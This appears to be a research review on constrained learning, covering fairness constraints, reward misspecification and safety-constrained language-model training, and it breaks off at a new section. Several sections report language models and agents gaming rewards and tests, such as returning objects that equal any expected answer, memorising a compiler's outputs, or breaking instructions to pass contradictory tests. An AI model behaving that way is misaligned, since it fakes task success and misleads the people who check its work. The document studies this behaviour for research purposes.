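*Everywhere Learning*, from June 2026, studies this kind of requirement. The problem is to minimise an average loss while keeping another loss below a limit on every input, except a set of probability zero. Each training example has its own constraint and multiplier.

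The main theorem for neural networks assumes that training finds the best model that meets the limit on every training example. With high probability, the share of new inputs that break the limit is then at most ζ_I, the estimation error ζ applied to the share of inputs that meet the limit. If ζ_I is 0.05, at least 95% of new inputs meet the limit, but the bound doesn't restrict how badly the others break it.

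The approximation error ν appears only in the bound on the main loss, through the duality gap, and not in this one. A richer model class may be needed to meet the limit on every training example, but it typically has a larger ζ_I. If a network can meet the limit on any sample and break it everywhere else, ζ_I is close to 1 and the guarantee is vacuous.

The corresponding result for dual training is that at least one minimiser of the Lagrangian meets the limit on every training example. This result is weaker than it appears. The proof replaces negative constraint values with zero, so it does not cover cases where slack in one model cancels a violation in another.

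For example, suppose there are two training examples. Model A exceeds the limit by 1 on the first and has slack of 1 on the second, while model B does the reverse. Both have a main loss of 0. Model D has slack of 1 on both examples and a main loss of 1. If both multipliers are 0.25, the Lagrangian is 0 for A and B and 0.5 for D, so only A and B minimise it, and each breaks the limit on one example. No other multipliers give a higher dual value, because the Lagrangians of A and B always sum to zero and so the smaller of the two is never above zero.

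Rare inputs cause a separate difficulty, which *Everywhere Learning* illustrates with a model that has one parameter, θ. The task is to minimise (θ − 1)² while keeping θ at or below every possible input x between 0 and 1. The solution is θ = 0, with a loss of 1. Training on a sample instead sets θ to the smallest x observed. If the probability of an input below t is about e^(−1/t) for small t, that smallest x is about 0.14 with 1,000 examples and 0.07 with a million. The corresponding losses are about 0.73 and 0.86, which are below 1 only because the sample contains no very small inputs. A thousand times more data only halves the error in θ, and increasing capacity would not reduce it.

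The remedy is to cap every multiplier at a number γ, which is equivalent to letting any example exceed its limit with a penalty of γ per unit. A lower cap makes the solution easier to estimate from a sample but permits larger violations.

One experiment trained a network to predict whether a team of language-model agents would solve a coding problem. Most of the problems came from MBPP and the rest from HumanEval. The constraint limited the cross-entropy loss on each prediction. Without a cap on the multipliers, nearly every test example had a loss below 1.5, which means the network gave the correct answer a probability of at least 22%.

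With γ = 1, the loss on HumanEval problems was 11.2% lower than with ordinary training, and accuracy was 10.0% higher. On MBPP problems, the loss was 41.1% higher, but accuracy was only 0.7% lower. The constraint made training focus less on examples the network already classified correctly and more on harder ones. The experiment did not vary the network's size.

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, fine-tune language models with a limit on each example. They let training relax individual limits, with a penalty for doing so, and report smaller extreme violations with performance largely intact.

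### A second network for the multipliers

Giving each training example its own multiplier leaves new examples without one. In *Learning Samples Importance* (September 2026), Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro therefore train a second network to predict the multiplier from the example.

The theorem bounds the average amount by which new inputs exceed the limit, counting inputs within the limit as zero. It covers every minimiser of the Lagrangian at the learned multipliers, but it requires a strongly convex main loss, convex constraints and strict feasibility. A requirement that a sum be within 0.01 of one can meet the last condition, but a requirement that it equal one exactly cannot.

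Here the predictor's capacity does affect the bound on violations, through its approximation error ν. If the theorem's other constants are 1 and there is no other error, the bound is 4√ν, so it shrinks only with the square root of ν, as in the theorem of Elenter and colleagues. The multiplier network's approximation error and the estimation errors also appear under square roots. Even if both networks approximate perfectly, estimation errors of 0.01 leave a bound of about 0.25.

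Boero and colleagues tested the method on a standard model of a power grid with 30 connection points. For a given pattern of demand, the predictor sets generation and voltages to minimize cost within the grid's physical limits. The table compares learned multipliers with a separate set of multipliers for each training case. Violations are percentages of the permitted range.

| Multipliers | Mean violation | Largest violation in a case, averaged over cases | Worst violation in any case | Cost relative to the optimum |
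|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by a network | 2.70% | 6.26% | 15.80% | −3.63% |
| Separate for each case | 0.49% | 1.83% | 19.94% | +0.18% |

They describe the violations as similar in scale, but the mean violation is more than five times larger with the multiplier network. The negative cost difference results from these violations, since a solution that respects every limit cannot cost less than the optimum.

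The multiplier network did better on other tasks. In one, a language model had to forget 400 question-and-answer pairs about invented authors. Both methods met the limits on almost all the pairs, and the multiplier network changed the model's other answers slightly less.

Boero and colleagues also checked whether the predicted multipliers identify which constraints are active (hold with no slack) on unseen examples. They measured the probability that an active constraint receives a higher multiplier than an inactive one, which is 0.5 for random guesses. This probability was 0.94 for the coding-agent task, 0.92 for handwritten digits, 0.88 for the power grid and 0.71 for forgetting.

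The coding-agent experiments used multiplier networks of different sizes and kept the predictor at about 27 million parameters. Larger multiplier networks ranked the constraints more accurately, up to about 10 million parameters. As the networks grew, their approximation error fell sharply, while their generalisation error first rose and then levelled off. On the handwritten digits, where training data were more plentiful, the generalisation error stayed roughly constant. These experiments support the theory's account of the multiplier network, but they do not test whether a larger predictor would violate its constraints less often.

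## Face recognition and chest X-rays: meeting one fairness requirement at another's expense

Limiting the gap between two groups does not limit the gaps between other groups. A network can treat men and women equally well on average and still do much worse for older people than for younger ones. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues tested fairness methods on large image networks and found cases where narrowing the gap between the sexes widened gaps by age or race.

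### Sex and age in chest X-rays

Their medical task used CheXpert, a collection of about 224,000 chest X-rays labeled for five conditions. The team fine-tuned a 121-layer network and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it.

They tried three penalties. The equal-loss penalty is proportional to the difference between the average losses for men and women. The equalised-odds penalty is a smooth stand-in for differences in false positive and false negative rates, and the disparate-impact penalty is a smooth stand-in for unequal rates of positive predictions. The table shows the difference in AUC between the sexes for consolidation, in which fluid replaces the air in part of a lung. The last column averages the test gaps for all five conditions.

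| Penalty | Images used for the penalty | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap | Average test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.088 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss | Training | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.028 |
| Equalised odds | Training | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.116 | 0.087 |
| Disparate impact | Training | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.106 | 0.076 |
| Equal loss | Validation | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.185 | 0.062 |
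| Equalised odds | Validation | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.093 | 0.091 |
| Disparate impact | Validation | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.072 | 0.054 |

The training gap was close to zero even without a penalty, so the penalties had little to correct during training, as with MinDiff. Only the equal-loss penalty on training images reduced the average test gap. For consolidation, it cut the gap between men and women from 0.088 to 0.016, mostly because the AUC for men fell from 0.896 to 0.835. The AUC for women rose only from 0.808 to 0.819. Cherepanova and colleagues also show, in a chart without exact figures, that AUC differed more between neighbouring age groups for this network than for the one trained without a penalty.

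The test set had only 234 images, about 105 of them of women, which is too few to support much confidence in any of these gaps. If 15 of those women had consolidation, the AUC for women would have a standard error of about 0.07. On the roughly 45,000 validation images, the gap was 0.006 before any penalty, so there may have been little disparity to remove. The results also varied erratically with the strength of the penalty. The disparate-impact penalty gave a test gap of 0.106 at the strength in the table and 0.007 at a tenth of that strength. Dividing the test images by age makes the comparison even noisier.

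In all three cases, the average test gap was larger with a penalty computed on held-out images than with no penalty. The team attributes this to overfitting to those images and to penalties that were poor proxies for the gap. For the equal-loss penalty, the second explanation fits better, because equal losses do not imply equal AUCs and the gap tripled even on the images used to compute the penalty.

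Cotter and colleagues used held-out data only to set the multipliers. Here the held-out penalty also changed the network's weights, so the network could fit the held-out images too. This failure is therefore not evidence against their method.

### Recognising people outside the training set

The second task was face recognition on CelebA. Each network converted a photograph into a list of numbers and identified the person by finding the photograph on file whose numbers were closest. Training used more than 185,000 photographs of 9,177 people, and the test used photographs of 1,000 other people. The networks recognised men more often than women, even though the women had more photographs on average.

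The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, for networks with 18 and 152 layers. The validation photographs are new pictures of people in the training set.

| Method | 18 layers, validation | 18 layers, test | 152 layers, validation | 152 layers, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Equal-loss penalty | 5.6 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Wider margin for women | 3.9 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 8.1 |
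| Random labels for 30% of men's photographs | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

The training loss pushes photographs of different people apart by a set margin, and the third method roughly doubles that margin for women. In the larger network, this nearly closed the gap for people seen in training but nearly doubled it for new people.

The wider margin also affected racial groups unequally. On a separate set of photographs with race labels, it lowered accuracy by 4.6 points for Asian people and by 2.6 points for Indian people. The accuracy gap between the best and worst recognised groups grew from 4.5 to 6.5 points.

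The study varied model size only between these two depths, and its X-ray experiments used a single architecture. Both face recognition networks fitted at least 94% of the training photographs of each sex, so there is no low-capacity network for comparison. The margin results suggest that a larger network can overfit a fairness method more severely, but the other two methods gave similar test gaps at both sizes.

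### How a flexible boundary moves the disparity

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it accepts half of each sex and half of each race, even though it rejects every Black woman and every white man. They call this fairness gerrymandering.

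The example requires a model with some capacity. A linear classifier that sees only race and sex cannot represent the rule, because the scores of the two accepted groups would have to have the same sum as those of the two rejected groups. A small network with a hidden layer can represent it.

Cherepanova and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any case where greater parity on one attribute reduces parity on another. Suppose patients with a disease fall into four equal groups, and a classifier detects the disease in the following percentage of each group.

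| Classifier | Younger women | Older women | Younger men | Older men | Sex gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| First correction | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Second correction | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 10 |

Both corrections remove the sex gap and detect 80% of patients overall, so a constraint on sex does not favor the first over the second. A classifier that must treat younger and older women alike cannot produce the second, but a flexible network can produce either. Which one it learns may depend on which women's images are easiest to reclassify together.

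This kind of harm can occur without high model capacity. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen and Sarro (2023) compared 11 methods across several datasets and types of model. On average, improving fairness for one attribute reduced fairness for another that the method was not designed to address in 57.5% of scenarios.

A penalty can also narrow a gap by making the classifier worse for everyone. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found that penalties that reduced the difference in true positive rates on CelebA also lowered accuracy for the worst-off group, and they recommend reporting that group's accuracy. Once a network fits its training data, such a penalty has little to correct, but it can still disrupt training. That disruption can itself narrow the gap, because a classifier that guesses at random has equal true positive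 rates across groups. In the face-recognition experiments, the strongest equal-loss penalty cut the 18-layer network's test gap to 1.2 points, but the network recognised only 7.1% of men's photographs and 5.9% of women's.

### Inferring sex from the photograph

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) notes that levelling down occurs only when a model is expressive enough to treat groups differently. A network that classifies photographs usually is, even if sex is not one of its inputs, because it can infer sex from the picture. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, show that networks trained for demographic parity often use such inferences to treat groups differently.

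Suppose an unconstrained classifier applies CelebA's label "attractive" to 60% of women and 20% of men, and a constraint requires equal rates. Earlier work proved that the most accurate classifier under such a constraint uses a different threshold for each group. Here it lowers the threshold for men and raises it for women, which changes only the borderline decisions.

Lohaus and colleagues first checked whether the penalised networks encoded the protected attribute. They trained 50-layer networks for 72 pairs of a target label and a protected attribute, using 12 penalty strengths for each pair. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from its last layer. In 71 of the 72 pairs, these predictions tended to be more accurate when the penalty was stronger. When the target was attractiveness and the protected attribute was sex, accuracy rose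 by more than eight percentage points to 98%.

A network may represent a person's sex without using it, so the team also compared decisions. They trained a network with two outputs: f(x), a score for attractiveness, and g(x), an estimate of sex that is close to 1 for men and 0 for women. They combined these as

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂,

and classified a person as attractive if F(x) was positive. With a₁ = 2 and a₂ = −1, for example, a man and a woman who both have f(x) = 0.5 receive combined scores of 1.5 and −0.5, so only the man gets the label. Both outputs are linear functions of the last layer, so a single output can compute the sum. The result has the same architecture as an ordinary network, with the different thresholds hidden in its weights.

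The team chose a₁ and a₂ to imitate each penalised network. The imitation agreed with the original about as often as a second penalised network did when trained from a different random start. They then replaced each person's g(x) with the median value for the other sex. In the fairest networks, this changed up to 30% of decisions, compared with about 7% when they retrained a network.

For smiling, where the penalty reduced the disparity only from 0.15 to 0.10, the swap changed few decisions and the result was inconclusive. Because the swap was made in the imitation, it supports a conclusion about the overall pattern of decisions but not about why a person received a particular decision. The team found similar behaviour in a small network designed for mobile phones, but did not vary network size systematically.

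### Compliance or gaming?

This is constraint gaming if the constraint was meant to keep a person's sex from influencing the decision, because the network meets the measured requirement while defeating its purpose. It isn't gaming if the goal was only equal selection rates. A designer who has both goals needs a second constraint.

The distinction matters under US law. A 1991 amendment to the Civil Rights Act bans different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests, even as affirmative action. An appendix to *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* describes a range of legal opinion. Kroll and colleagues think it is safest to build non-discrimination into an algorithm's design, while Hellman argues that using protected attributes at decision time is sometimes acceptable. Bent argues that using racial data with a fairness constraint, even only during training, shows an intent to treat races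 differently.

Lohaus and colleagues take a position between Kroll's and Bent's, and think a system's legality depends on its details. They conclude that the networks they analysed would probably be unlawful in many US settings, and call for legal reform to permit such methods. They also identify a possible defence for cases where the training labels are biased against a group. Two people with the same unconstrained score may then not be equally qualified, so different thresholds could correct an error in the score.

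Cherepanova and colleagues trained a second network to alter the 152-layer face recogniser's features until a classifier could no longer predict sex from them. When the training penalty applied to men's photographs, the accuracy gap between the sexes fell from 4.6 to 1.8 points, but accuracy fell for both. When it applied to women's photographs, the gap rose to 8.4 points.

### Constraining every subgroup

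Kearns and colleagues propose to prevent gerrymandering by applying the fairness constraint to many subgroups, such as every combination of the protected attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations. If 100,000 people were spread evenly across them, each would contain about 98 people, too few to measure its error rate precisely.

One way to handle small groups is to multiply each group's disparity by its share of the population. A limit of 0.005 on that product permits a disparity of 50 percentage points for a group that makes up 1% of the population. The sample needed to guarantee accurate estimates of every product grows with the complexity of the subgroup family plus that of the classifier family, so a model with greater capacity needs more data for the same guarantee.

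Having many multipliers is less of an obstacle. Kearns and colleagues replace them with an auditor, an algorithm that searches in each round of training for the subgroup whose fairness constraint is most severely violated. This search is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods often work as substitutes. On crime data with 18 protected attributes, the approach approximately equalised false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups. It outputs a random mixture of classifiers.

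In *Balancing Act*, Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023) studied pruning, which removes most of a trained network's weights. They limited how much more accuracy any group could lose than the dataset as a whole. They kept a separate multiplier for each of up to 100 groups, which added negligible computation. Because a training batch may contain very few members of a group, they estimated each group's accuracy from its most recent examples across several batches.

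When the groups were 100 categories of photographs and the limit was 2 points, the largest excess loss was 1.6 points on the training data and 13.8 points on the test data. Without constraints, it was 14.3 points on the test data.

Another experiment comes closer to testing capacity. In it, models with different shares of their weights removed predicted race from photographs of faces. The groups were ten combinations of race and sex. The table gives the largest excess loss in percentage points.

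| Weights removed | Limit | Training, unconstrained | Training, constrained | Test, unconstrained | Test, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 3 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 92.5% | 3 | 30.7 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

Networks with more remaining weights had smaller violations on the training data, with or without constraints. The test figures show no clear trend, and most varied by about a point between runs. The limit also changed between rows, so this is not a controlled comparison of sizes.

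The results for men whose race was recorded as "other" help to explain the contrast. The original network classified 99% of them correctly in training but 26% in the test. Removing 92.5% of the weights cut training accuracy to 64%, and the constraint raised it to 92%. The pruned network's test accuracy was 27% without the constraint and 30% with it, a difference within the variation between runs, so the constraint had mostly preserved memorised answers.

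Hashemizadeh et al., Cherepanova et al. and Lohaus et al. did not train networks over a range of sizes while keeping the data and subgroup constraints fixed, so their experiments cannot establish whether greater capacity makes it easier to satisfy many subgroup constraints on new data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, warns that common methods often satisfy constraints on single attributes while violating them for combinations of attributes, but it relies on experiments from 2019 and does not test the effect of capacity.

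Theory gives reason to expect larger networks to help with one subgroup requirement, calibration. A predictor is calibrated for a group if about 30% of the members given a predicted probability of 30% have the outcome, and likewise for other probabilities. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for all but at most (k + 2)/α network sizes, any network that minimises squared error over the whole population is calibrated to within √α on every group that a network with k neurons can identify.

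The proof uses the fact that correcting miscalibration reduces the loss. If a network were miscalibrated by more than √α on some group, adding about k neurons to correct it would lower the squared error by more than α. The minimum squared error lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as networks get larger, so an improvement this large is possible at only a limited number of sizes.

The theorem assumes exact or near-exact minimisation over the population and does not account for sampling error or the training algorithm. It also concerns calibration, which does not guarantee equal error rates or equal selection rates. As in the definition used by Kearns and colleagues, small groups count for less. With k = 100 and α = 0.01, the theorem allows up to 10,200 exceptional sizes and an error of 0.1, which places no restriction on a group smaller than a tenth of the population. Reducing the error to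 0.01 would protect groups as small as about 1% of the population, but would raise the limit on exceptional sizes to just over a million.

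## Simulated traffic and epidemics: larger policies and imperfect measures

A classifier that equalises selection rates by inferring each person's sex is gaming its constraint only if the designers wanted sex to play no part. Simulations remove this doubt because researchers can state exactly what they want and compute it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this for four simulated tasks in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained networks of different sizes on faulty measures of what they wanted and compared the results.

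The experiments used reinforcement learning, in which training adjusts a network, called a policy, to choose actions that earn as much of a numerical reward as possible. The policies were trained on a faulty reward, called a proxy. A separate true reward was used only to score the resulting behaviour.

### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies for four tasks: driving some of the cars on a busy highway, setting social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. They varied the width and depth of the networks, which changed the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the task.

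| Task | True objective | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell with size | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Acceleration penalised too lightly | No | No |
| Traffic | The same | Lane changes penalised too lightly | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | The same | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | The same | Speed monitored only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
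| COVID | Low economic, health and political costs | Health cost weighted too lightly | No | No |
| COVID | The same | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Smooth movement weighted too lightly | No | No |
| Riverraid | Points | Shooting penalised | No | No |
| Insulin | Low expected cost to the patient | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell under five of the nine proxies as the networks grew. In four of those cases it dropped suddenly at a certain size, when the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour.

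The clearest case is a highway merge, where the proxy rewarded a high average speed instead of a short average commute. Small policies merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger policies stopped their cars on the ramp so that the cars already on the highway, which were far more numerous, never had to slow down.

Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 22 metres per second. If it stays on the ramp, the other 20 travel at 25, and the average speed of all 21 rises to 23.8. But if it waits there for an hour, the average time to cover a kilometre rises from 45 seconds to about 210.

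Two of the other falls in true reward depend on a debatable definition of that reward. In the COVID simulation, larger policies tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure because imposing rules before people can see an outbreak may cause unrest. In the insulin task, larger policies lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues assumed, the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented, so the result is worse only for a patient who would choose the cheapest treatment.

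Greater size did not cause this harm in Riverraid. One proxy rewarded the policy for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the game awards points for destroying enemies. Larger policies shot less but steered better, and they scored by surviving long enough to pass more checkpoints. Some policies exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running, but Pan and colleagues do not link this to size.

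They also strengthened policies in other ways. Under the Riverraid proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, larger networks did no harm, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic task, giving a policy of fixed size finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward roughly unchanged.

These results date from 2022 and rest on few policies. The team's benchmark includes 23 policies for the average-speed proxy, and one author labelled 7 of them problematic. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reuse the traffic, COVID and insulin tasks, but the 2026 paper trains one fixed architecture per task, so it does not repeat the comparison of model sizes.

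### A constraint with the same fault

The nine proxies were objectives, so training pushed them as high as it could. A constraint affects training only until the model meets its limit. In the highway example, the model can keep average speed at or above 21 metres per second without holding the car back, but it can reach a minimum of 23 only by doing so.

A faulty constraint can also allow a harmful model that has a lower main loss than the alternatives. For example, we can add a model D, whose loss is 0.2 below A's, to models A, B and C from the hand-worked example. The measured constraint value might come from a learned safety cost.

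| Model | Loss | Measured constraint value | True constraint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.2 | −1 | 2 |

D's Lagrangian, −0.2 − λ, is lower than any other model's at every multiplier. The dual function therefore peaks at λ = 0 with a value of −0.2. D also has the lowest loss of the models that appear feasible, so the constrained optimum is also −0.2 and the duality gap is zero. Dual ascent selects D in every round because the measured slack keeps the multiplier at zero.

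This run is ideal by duality theory's tests. The dual value is exact, the minimiser is unique and the last model satisfies the measured constraint with a margin. Yet D violates the true requirement by 2, while model A, which the constraint correctly excludes, violates it by only 1.

The theorems do not account for this problem because the true requirement does not appear in the Lagrangian. They bound the error relative to the measured constraint. Bounding the true violation also requires δ, the largest amount by which any model's true constraint value exceeds its measured one. A model that satisfies the measured constraint then violates the true one by at most δ. With A, B and C alone, δ is 0, and adding D raises it to 3.

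Like the estimation error ζ, δ is a maximum over the whole class of models, so adding models can raise it but never lower it. Adding models has the opposite effect on the approximation error ν. In the theorem of Elenter and colleagues, a smaller ν brings the network's measured constraint values closer to those of the ideal solution. If the ideal solution exploits a fault in the measure, the theorem gives no reason to expect a richer network to avoid exploiting it too.

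### When added capacity reaches such a model

The measure must have an error that some model in the larger class can exploit, exploiting it must lower the loss, and training must find that model.

The error can be hard to spot in advance. In most of the experiments by Pan and colleagues, the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation across runs of the same policy, even where policies exploited the proxy. The correlation was lower for trained policies than for policies at the start of training. A measure that tracks the true reward on ordinary behaviour may therefore still have a large δ.

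The exploit has an advantage over honest models with a similar measured constraint value, but it need not beat the best feasible model. Suppose that D's loss is 0.7 and C's is 0.4. C is now the best model that appears feasible, and training would return it if D were absent. But the Lagrangians of A and D cross at 0.35, below C's 0.4, so dual ascent alternates between A and D and never selects C. D has a higher loss than C but a lower loss than B, which has the same measured constraint value as D and a loss of 1.

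Greater capacity can also reduce the gain from using a trick by making honest solutions easier. In Riverraid, for example, a policy that steers well gains less from a trick.

Whether a model learns the exploit during training depends on much more than its size. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) carried out 325 training runs in which language models learned to solve programming problems under a reward with a known loophole. They recorded when each model first exploited the loophole in at least half of its attempts. Models that used the loophole more often before training did not always reach that point sooner. Sampling more attempts per problem made models reach it sooner, as did putting easy problems first. Results also differed between repeated runs of the same recipe.

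They also built a simulator of this process and fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its predictions of the median time when exploitation took over in a model with 4 billion parameters were off by 11% on average. They used the simulator to choose orderings of the same problems, which delayed the takeover in real training by 97% on average compared with four standard orderings.

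### Size under a fixed recipe

Three studies from 2026 train language models of several sizes on the same faulty reward, and their results point in three directions.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found more exploitation in larger models. The models wrote programs, and the reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. For example, a program could return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. The team counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on these tests and at most 10% on a complete set.

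Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found less. Their models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, with a reward that checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusal. They used a much larger model to judge which responses exploited the reward.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), model size made almost no difference. Models answered medical questions, and a weak language model graded each answer against a checklist. The team calculated the share of newly credited checklist items that three stronger judges all rejected.

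| Study | Parameters, in billions | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues | 1.5, 7, 14 | 8%, 48%, 65% of programs |
| Yao and colleagues | 2, 4, 8, 32 | 42.6%, 33.2%, 19.1%, 18.3% of responses |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7, 14, 32 | From about 39% of new credits to about 64% at every size |

An older experiment also found little effect of size. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters on a learned reward. The difference between a policy's score on that reward and its score from a larger reference model was almost the same for both sizes.

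The difficulty of the exploit may account for much of the disagreement. Writing an object that equals everything takes some programming skill, which the smallest model may have lacked. Refusing takes no such skill, but larger models gain less from it because they are better at answering questions about images. A lenient grader gives credit for incomplete answers from a model of any size. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports, consistent with this account, that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length. But none of these studies varied the difficulty of the exploit while keeping the task and the models fixed.

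The falling rates in the image experiment also need careful interpretation because they count every response that the judge classed as an exploit, including failures that the model may have had before this training. The 32-billion-parameter model was still not a success, since 54.9% of its responses were worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning.

The effect of size also depended on the training algorithm. In a more extreme test, Yao and colleagues rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalised everything else. As models grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, exploitation fell from 67.2% to 45.5% under the DAPO algorithm but stayed between 67% and 68% under RLOO.

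In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of "why reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter". They attribute exploitation to measures that discard information, strong optimisation, and models and their evaluators adapting to each other. The mechanism is plausible, but the size comparisons do not support a general rule that exploitation worsens with size.

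### Training time and type

A model can first improve at the intended task and then start exploiting flaws in its tests during a single training run. Beigi and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model reached its best score on the complete tests, 0.49, near step 100. Sustained exploitation began around step 164, and by the end of training the model scored 0.12 on the complete tests and 0.86 on the faulty ones.

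The training step at which researchers compare models can therefore reverse the result. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories that another language model preferred, and rated the stories with a separate judge of 32 billion parameters. The rating of a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a judge fitted to this task peaked at 803, then fell to 501 at step 460. A policy of the same size trained with an off-the-shelf judge had a lower peak but was rated 542 at that step. Comparing model sizes only at the last step could mislead in the same way.

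*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) separates the type of training from model size by comparing four pairs of models, each a model and a version of it with further reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. It tests them in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a customer-service agent could share its rating link mainly with friendly customers.

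The further training raised the rate of exploitation by between 32% and 170% without adding parameters. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Part of the increase reflects improved ability, because some of the original models made too little progress on the harder tasks to exploit anything. Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested exploited more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

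### General capability

Finished models differ in data, training and developer as well as size, so comparisons between them don't isolate the effect of size. The results also reverse depending on whether an honest solution exists.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. More capable models generally passed more often on tasks that involved repairing real software. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, passed 76% of the tasks with one altered test and 54% of those with two contradictory tests.

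However, capability alone did not determine how often models broke the instructions. Two newer and more capable Claude models broke them less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7. On a set of shorter problems, stricter wording in the prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on building programs such as databases and compilers. The agents check their work against visible tests of individual features, and hidden tests combine the same features. Honest work can pass every test. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones.

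This difference includes incompetence as well as deliberate tricks. An agent may implement each database command correctly but fail to make them work together. Another agent replaced a compiler with a 2,900-line table of memorised answers. Both count as constraint gaming, which need not be deliberate. Stronger models are better at building the whole system, so they have less to gain from a program that satisfies only the visible tests.

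The agents' scores on the two sets of tests still differed, and the gap tended to be larger for bigger programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only part of the variation. Giving agents more attempts to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap.

### Improving the measure

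In the medical experiment, the choice of grader mattered far more than the size of the policy. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of new credits that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one. Yao and colleagues also found that a better reward helped at every size. When they rewarded agreement with reference answers, exploitation fell from 42.6% to 25.5% in the smallest model and from 18.3% to 11.9% in the largest.

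A more accurate grader cannot make up for what a checklist leaves out. Even with the stronger grader, judges using the checklist preferred Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model, while the same kind of judges without the checklist preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete, which the checklist rewarded, but less accurate and less concise.

Accuracy on a fixed test set also doesn't guarantee that a measure will remain reliable during training. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often on pairs of human-written stories, but policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher peak quality in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge had also learned by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not have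 caused the difference.

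## Language models trained under safety constraints

Neural networks often score a chatbot's responses during training. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they find more helpful. A cost model learns in a similar way to score how harmful a response is. Constrained alignment maximises the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

As a minimisation, the problem is to

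minimise β·KL(π, π_ref) − E[r] subject to b − (E[s] − E_ref[s]) ≤ 0.

The policy π gives the model's probability for each response to each prompt. Its responses have an average reward E[r] and an average safety score E[s], where s is the cost with its sign reversed. The reference model π_ref is the chatbot before this stage of training, and E_ref[s] is its average safety score. The user chooses b, the required gain in safety. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalises drift from the reference model, with strength β.

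### Policies that randomise

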